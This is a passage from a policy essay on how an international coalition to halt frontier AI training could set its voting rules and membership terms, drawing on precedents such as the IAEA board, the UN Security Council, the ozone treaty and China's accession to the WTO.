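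The Banzhaf index measures this. Take every possible combination of members voting yes. A member casts a deciding vote if the motion passes with its support and would fail without it. The index is the member's share of all the deciding votes:

power of a member = its deciding votes ÷ all members' deciding votes.

Suppose that two leaders hold 4 votes each, three small states hold 1 each, and a decision needs 6 of the 11 votes. A leader's vote is decisive when it joins the other leader and at most one small state (four ways), or two or three small states without the other leader (another four), so each leader is decisive in eight cases. A small state's vote is decisive only when it joins one leader and one other small state, which can happen in four ways. The total is 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 28, so each leader has 8/28 of the power, or 28.6 per cent, and each small state has 4/28, or 14.3 per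 cent.

Now suppose a decision needs 8 votes. One leader and all three small states together have only 7, so nothing passes without both leaders. The two leaders have exactly 8, so they need nobody else. The small states still have one vote each, but their voting power has fallen to zero.

| Votes needed, of 11 | Power of each leader | Power of each small state | Combinations that pass, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
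| 6 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 16 |
| 7 | 36.4% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 8 |
| 9 | 41.2% | 5.9% | 7 |
| 10 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 4 |
| 11 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Each state's power matches its share of the votes only when the threshold is 7 votes. At 8, the five-member body works like MIRI's council of two, and the other three governments' votes cannot change the outcome. Founders who wanted to look generous could offer votes to everyone and keep control by choosing the threshold, so a government should calculate its power under the proposed threshold before it signs. At 11, all five states have equal power, but any one of them can block every decision.

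The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but in practice governments vote in some combinations more often than others. If the two leaders always agreed, the small states would have no influence at a threshold of 6 either. If the leaders always disagreed, whichever leader won over two of the three small states would prevail. The United States and China are rivals, so a low threshold could give small states more influence than the index suggests, though it would also expose them to more pressure. The index doesn't measure that pressure or the advantage of writing the proposals.

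### How existing bodies divide power

The council proposed by Scher and colleagues only slightly resembles its stated model, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear inspections. The board has 35 seats. The outgoing board designates 13 members, mostly because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. The United States and China always have seats, but each has one vote and neither has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia opposed, a finding that China could have blocked alone under MIRI's rules.

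A board modeled on the nuclear one would guarantee the AI leaders seats without letting any of them block an inspection. But the great powers may tolerate being outvoted on the nuclear board partly because it cannot impose sanctions and refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where they have vetoes.

At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on how much each member contributes. The most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, is the only country that can block them alone. In 2010 the members agreed to shift some voting weight towards China, India and other growing economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. A halt coalition that copied the Fund but weighted votes by compute would be more lopsided still. By RAND's count, the United States would have 77 per cent of the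 votes and could pass most decisions by itself.

A resolution of the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto from the five permanent members. On the Banzhaf index, each permanent member has 16.7 per cent of the voting power and each elected member has 1.7 per cent, if abstentions by permanent members are treated as vetoes, which simplifies the real rule. The ten elected members together have about as much power as one permanent member. In 1965 the Council grew from 11 seats to 15 to give newer states more places, but the five permanent members kept their vetoes. Countries that want an AI council to expand would therefore need to consider its voting rules as well as its membership.

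The ozone treaty's voting rules balance rich and poor states without giving any single country a veto. Under the original 1987 text, a vote to tighten the limits on a chemical needed two-thirds of the members, and those members had to account for at least half of its consumption. That gave the heaviest users, mostly rich countries, great weight. In 1990 the members agreed to replace the consumption test with a double majority. A proposal now needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Once approved, it binds every member, even those that voted against it. In practice the members have reached these decisions by consensus, but each side bargains knowing that it could not win a vote without support from the other.

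The committee that runs the treaty's aid fund has seven members from donor states and seven from recipient states, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. This prevents donors from setting the terms of the aid alone and recipients from voting themselves more money. A threshold of 10 has the same effect in the five-state example, because a proposal then needs the votes of both leaders and two of the three small states.

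### The United Nations and AI

The United Nations has two bodies that give most countries some voice on AI, but neither can make rules. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. According to its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, whereas a halt would also have to cover military data centres.

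The Trump administration objected even to this. When the Assembly came to appoint the experts, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay siding with the United States, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all. The United States and China, which would found MIRI's halt, therefore disagree about whether the UN should be involved, and this American government seems unlikely to let the General Assembly set a training ceiling.

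The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants came from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the meeting that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", and warned that the concentration of power would get harder to undo (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Later he said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The co-chair from El Salvador spoke of member states that were "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

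The preparations for Geneva also give some evidence of how a majority of governments might vote. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in, and that governments were the only kind of participant to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments that want data centres and engineers would not necessarily vote to raise a training ceiling, and nobody asked them about one. But their ranking gives advocates of a halt some reason to worry about letting a simple majority set the ceiling.

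EJIL: Talk! finds that governments disagreed even about whether human rights belong in the discussion. The one recurring theme that might produce commitments was access to the technology and the ability to govern it. The Scientific Panel's first report defines the gap between countries to include their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as their access to it. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That could make the panel more useful to a halt coalition, which would need someone other than its founders to judge whether the danger had passed.

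On 23 November Guterres went further, asking governments at a summit on AI safety in Barbados to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The proposed contents include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to carry these out, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that members should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

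Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Someone who believed that developers had already lost that capacity could cite this in favour of stopping, though Guterres did not propose a halt and said he did not want to stop innovation.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, and that a country buying AI should be able to shut off the supplier's models in an emergency. This shutoff power would be a kind of veto within the buyer's own borders and would need no votes in an international council. It would protect Barbados from a dangerous service but give it no influence over what others trained. According to Xinhua, Mottley also wanted countries to be free to develop and use AI as they saw fit, which a low ceiling would restrict.

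The framework's prospects are uncertain. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027, when its chairs must consult governments on "common understandings", and the General Assembly has so far authorised no later session. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their own discussion of the summits found the Geneva talks abstract and the way forward unclear. More than one participant, though, also saw the talks as the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

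### Legitimacy, speed and votes to weaken a halt

A government is more likely to obey an unwelcome rule if it helped to make it. A halt would need many governments to obey such rules for years, by passing laws, searching for hidden chips and letting foreign inspectors in. A council of two could announce a lower ceiling in an afternoon, but 190 other states would have to enforce it, and some of the time saved in deciding might be lost in persuading them to comply.

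Giving every state an equal vote also raises problems. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, and states with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. The two leading states could also leave if outvoted, and a resolution passed by 150 votes to 2 would not stop frontier AI if those two refused to obey it. The founders' vetoes partly reflect a power they would have anyway, as the great powers' vetoes did in 1945.

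That reasoning supports a veto over obligations the founders would have to carry out themselves. It is much less persuasive for a veto over how benefits are distributed or an inspection in Brazil, since the United States could lose a vote on either and still have no good reason to abandon the halt.

Advocates of a halt fear above all that members would vote to relax it. A country with little AI might support higher limits to catch up, and a country that leads in AI could offer it aid or cheap chips in return for its vote. The leading countries might also want higher limits, because their companies could make the most use of them.

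The whaling moratorium is a rare example of a worldwide halt that states adopted by voting and some have since tried to lift. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the middle of the decade. Adopting the ban required a three-quarters majority, and so does lifting it. The members planned to reassess the ban by 1990, but it is still in force. Conservationists accused Japan of using aid to win small states' votes. In 2006 pro-whaling states won a vote declaring the ban no longer necessary, but the margin was 33 to 32, far short of the three-quarters needed to lift it.

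The high threshold protected the moratorium but did not make every country follow it. Norway used its right to object to the decision and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling. Whales can survive hunting by a few countries, but a single country that built superintelligence could endanger everyone, so an AI halt could not allow countries to opt out in these ways. The moratorium should also worry governments that expect an AI halt to be short. Members meant to reconsider it within a few years, but it has lasted for four decades because a minority can keep it in place.

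### Different majorities for different decisions

The coalition could make it easier to tighten the limits than to loosen them. In the five-state example, it might require 6 votes to lower the ceiling and 10 to raise it. A small state would have 14.3 per cent of the power in either case, but half of the possible combinations of votes would be enough to lower the ceiling and only one in eight to raise it. Giving small states a vote would then help safety, because one founder and two small states could lower the ceiling over the other founder's objection.

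A full set of rules might look like this:

| Decision | Possible rule | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the ceiling | The technical body's head acts at once; the change lapses unless a majority of members confirms it within 90 days | An outvoted founder might refuse to obey |
| Raise the ceiling | Two-thirds of members, including both founders and a majority of the non-leading states | An outdated ceiling might survive |
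| Restrict research | The technical body decides, and any ten members can appeal to the full membership | Experts from the leading states might dominate |
| Order an inspection | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members object, as for chemical weapons | States might use requests to harass rivals |
| Distribute chips, tools and money | An evenly split committee, with a majority of each group, as in the ozone fund | Payments might stall |
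| End the halt | The same majority as for raising the ceiling, after an independent scientific assessment | One founder might hold out |

The founders would lose control over inspections and benefits, where their claim to it is weakest, and keep a veto over raising the ceiling, where a veto is the cautious choice. The hardest power for them to give up would be blocking a lower ceiling. As a compromise, lowering it might require at least one founder to agree, which the threshold of 6 in the example already does.

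Members would not always agree on whether a change tightens or loosens the limits. For example, replacing the FLOP ceiling with a limit based on what a model can do would stop some runs the old rule allowed and allow others it stopped. Whoever classified the proposal would decide which majority it needed, and so perhaps whether it passed. The draft would also let the technical body make exceptions, such as authorising a medical model above the ceiling, subject to the founders' veto. A series of such exceptions for American and Chinese companies could loosen the halt for the leaders alone, so it would make sense to require the same majority for a large exception as for a higher ceiling.

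Making the halt hard to end is more awkward, because both caution and the leaders' commercial interests favor continuing it. If ending the halt takes 10 of 11 votes, any 2 votes can continue it. Each leader has 4, so either could do so alone. A founder whose companies earned well from the models they had kept could go on voting to continue the halt on safety grounds long after the danger had passed, and it would be hard to prove that profit was the reason.

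The members could deal with this by setting opposite defaults for the ceiling and for permission to keep using the older, stronger models. The ceiling would stay until a double majority voted to lift it, while the permission would expire after a fixed period unless a double majority renewed it. A founder that wanted its companies to keep their models would then have to persuade most of the other members, probably by offering better access or a share of the revenue. It would gain nothing commercially just by blocking the end of the halt. The other members would have lasting leverage that they could use without putting the ceiling at risk.

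## Who founds the coalition and on what terms others join

The founders would have to write the treaty's voting rules before most states had joined, so their first text would settle much, including how hard the treaty would be to change. Western democracies could begin a halt by themselves, the United States and China could begin one together, or all states could negotiate one through the United Nations.

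### Western democracies first

No one has drafted a plan for Western democracies to begin a halt alone. Amodei wants democracies to agree among themselves before turning to China, but the agreement would only slow AI development. The closest real precedent is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron of France held on 9 November 2026.

According to the first-day list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

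The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, and warn one another of serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. But the text sets no shared limit on risk and no training ceiling, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Calling the signatories a cartel would be odd, because they have agreed to restrict hardly anything.

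The Call is easy to join. The Canadian government described it as open to new endorsements, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. A state that joins this way endorses a finished text, which matters little for a voluntary declaration but would matter greatly for a halt.

Western founders of a real halt would also be short of time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the founders would have about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and they would be tempted to use that time to cut off China's chip supply rather than persuade it to join. If they did, China would have to stop while it was still behind, under an agreement it had no part in writing, and the cartel charge would be at its strongest.

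If the United States stayed out, as it did in Paris, its allies would still have some leverage. Dutch and Japanese firms make machines that every advanced chip factory needs, so their governments could in theory slow both American and Chinese developers. Neither government has suggested doing so, and Washington would probably retaliate.

### The United States and China together

In late September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up what the White House called a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Chinese state media confirmed it the next day, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

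Scher and colleagues include a hotline of this kind in the second stage of the build-up they sketch in an appendix to their draft. They call the sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | The United States and China | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration that rules out, among other things, striking first with AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals | Some may help to monitor AI; interested governments begin talking |
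| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year, and announce large training runs in advance | Report data centres and large models voluntarily, in a format based on the one the two powers use |
| 3 | Lead negotiations on the training ban and test ways to verify it | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | Carry out the same agreement |
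| 5 | Direct research towards making superintelligence safe | Take part in the research |
| 6 | Apply the solutions | Apply the solutions |

The two governments have taken these steps out of order. They have a hotline, but in September they issued separate statements instead of a joint declaration. For other states, the third stage matters most, because two governments would lead the negotiations on the ban while the rest mostly invested in research.

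Some of those terms may emerge even earlier. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he expected the United States and China to try to agree on basics "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A later treaty would probably reuse such a definition, so a developer in São Paulo might need permission for a training run under terms that two other governments had written for their own purposes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models, chip controls and expansion to international cooperation among the issues the two powers still need to address.

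A coalition founded jointly by the United States and China would not be Western-led. China could hardly complain of exclusion from a council on which it held one of two vetoes, although some Chinese commentators might still suspect a trap. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

But a joint start would invite the complaint that two powers were forming a monopoly. China made a similar complaint in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests. It denounced the treaty as an attempt to consolidate their nuclear monopoly, and tested its own bomb the following year. India is now in much the same position on AI, and MK's column already warns against a pause that preserves the lead of American and Chinese companies.

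This complaint has some force, because small cartels hold together best and a halt with two founders might likewise be easier to start and maintain. That stability would be less welcome to outsiders, who could not easily play one founder off against the other. The two powers would control the rules and most of the models that are kept, but their monopoly would be limited because neither could lawfully build anything stronger.

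### Everyone through the United Nations

Smaller states have already started a process aimed at the United Nations. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it a day later (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They want mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

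The Paris Call cites this appeal, and a Finnish minister said the UN summit in Barbados had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish government said the summit's main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, and that countries should share its benefits more evenly. So states without frontier AI can influence the agenda within weeks, although none of this amounts to a halt.

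Negotiating a treaty at the UN does not guarantee that every country helps write it. A UN committee of eighteen nations negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its American and Soviet co-chairs presented identical drafts in August 1967. The other members did win changes, above all the promise of disarmament talks in Article VI, but the smaller states gained no power to enforce that promise. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty only ten months after the first drafts.

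The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded more openly. The United States and seven other countries began drafting its statute, then in 1956 expanded the group to twelve by adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. A conference of 81 states adopted the statute that October, and the agency was in place by the following summer. India has sat on its board ever since.

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty shows the risk of giving too many states the power to delay. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, which has still not happened thirty years later. India, one of the 44, objected at the time to a clause that put pressure on it by naming it.

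| Who starts | Who writes the first text | What later members can change | Form of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western democracies | Washington and its allies, most likely | Whatever the founders allow | A Western cartel that holds China down |
| The United States and China | Two governments | Nothing without both founders, under MIRI's draft | A two-power monopoly |
| All states, through the UN | A drafting group, then a conference | A good deal before adoption, much less afterwards | Weak on procedure, but the unequal effect remains if leaders keep their models |

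### Terms that decide a late member's position

Founder privileges are powers that only the first members hold, such as the two seats on MIRI's proposed Executive Council. They can outlast the reason for granting them, as the permanent seats on the UN Security Council have.

A cut-off date determines a state's status by what the state had done by that day. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a date that had already passed when it was signed. The Allies set a future date at Yalta in February 1945, when they agreed to invite to the founding conference of the United Nations only states that had declared war by 1 March. Turkey and Egypt, among others, declared war days before the deadline. An AI treaty could use a past date for trained models and a future one for founding membership, which would give any government time to qualify as a founder.

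Open membership protects a state against exclusion, but it gives the new member no influence over the rules.

Under scheduled renegotiation, members must reconsider the terms at a fixed time, but they can easily let the date pass if nothing depends on it. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider holding a conference in 1955 to review the Charter. The Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time but never has. The regular reviews in MIRI's draft have the same weakness, since nothing would lapse if the founders ignored the findings.

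The right to leave gives a member some bargaining power if it can bear the losses. A state that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would have to give up its advanced chipmaking equipment and its large chip clusters, so South Korea could leave only by surrendering one of its biggest industries. The founders could leave more easily, because the council would oversee the surrender of a departing state's chips and nothing in the withdrawal article suspends a departing founder's vote on that council.

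### How China joined the World Trade Organization

China has experience of joining an international body late. It was one of the 23 original parties to the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), from which the World Trade Organization (WTO) grew, but the Nationalist government, by then on Taiwan, withdrew in 1950. Beijing applied to return in 1986 and negotiated for fifteen years. New members join the WTO on terms agreed with existing members, so each existing member could ask China for concessions.

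When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, it accepted obligations that the founding members did not have. For fifteen years other members could use prices from third countries to calculate anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods, which usually made the duties higher. For twelve years they could restrict a surge of Chinese imports more easily than a surge from elsewhere. China also promised to end export taxes on all but 84 types of product, although most older members remained free to tax exports.

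Despite that last promise, China taxed exports of raw materials and rare earths, arguing that it was protecting its environment and its people's health. It lost two WTO cases, in 2012 and 2014, partly because the judges ruled that the usual exceptions for such aims did not cover the extra promise. A state that joins a halt on special terms could likewise find it harder than a founder would to get an exception for the same good reason.

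Still, the bargain was probably worth it. China's exports of goods grew about sevenfold in ten years, though WTO membership was only one of the causes. China also gained the same vote as any other member and could bring its own cases. The harshest terms had end dates, although the European Union and the United States still refused to treat China as a market economy after the anti-dumping clause expired in 2016. China sued the European Union and then let the case lapse. A late member of MIRI's coalition would get a worse deal in two respects, because it would have no vote on the council and its unequal terms would never expire.

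### Which order of steps

States that would otherwise join later would have the most formal influence if all states negotiated the terms before any limit took effect. But American and Chinese companies would go on training models during the talks, and whatever they built would be added to the models they keep under a halt. After three years of talks, India could have a fairer treaty but be much further behind in AI. A state without frontier AI therefore has its own reason to want the leaders to stop early.

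The couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect the next contender to need is a rough guide to how long an interim agreement between the United States and China could last before it had to cover everyone. One workable order would be this:

1. The United States and China stop training above an agreed ceiling, under an interim agreement that names the date of a world conference.
2. A drafting group of about a dozen states, including India, Brazil, an African state and the main chip suppliers, starts on the permanent treaty within weeks.
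3. The conference amends and adopts the text within two years.
4. The treaty takes effect once both founders and a fixed number of other states, some from every region, have ratified it.

This would bring other states in at the third stage of the build-up in MIRI's appendix, while the terms were still open. Requiring a number of ratifications from each region would make those states' ratifications valuable. Naming only the two founders as states that must ratify would avoid the problem with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it.

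The interim agreement might become permanent by default. Governments began applying the GATT "provisionally" in 1948, while they waited for a proper trade organisation, and did so for 47 years. The interim text should therefore set out what happens if the conference fails. The ceiling could stay, but the permission for kept models could expire, and a board like the IAEA's could take over the control of inspections and benefits that the founders had held alone. The founders would then lose something by stalling. Other states might stall instead if they preferred that fallback to any treaty on offer, so negotiators would have to choose a fallback that neither side much wanted.

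It is harder to decide how much outsiders may train during the two years. An interim ceiling that bound only the founders would answer much of the charge, but others could use the time to catch up, which would use up the safety margin and give them a reason to prolong the talks. If the founders imposed the ceiling on everyone by withholding chips, two powers would again be dictating terms. They could instead keep selling chips to any state that took part in the conference and accepted inspections, and let it train up to the level of the best open-weight models. Advocates of a strict halt would see that as a serious risk, and they may be right.

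The United States and China might also refuse to sign an agreement that took away some of their privileges after two years. The Trump administration objected even to a UN panel that can only write reports. Both governments sit on the IAEA's board without a veto, but IAEA inspections have never threatened their arsenals. Other states would have the most leverage before the interim agreement took effect, when the founders still needed their help to track chips and search for hidden data centres.
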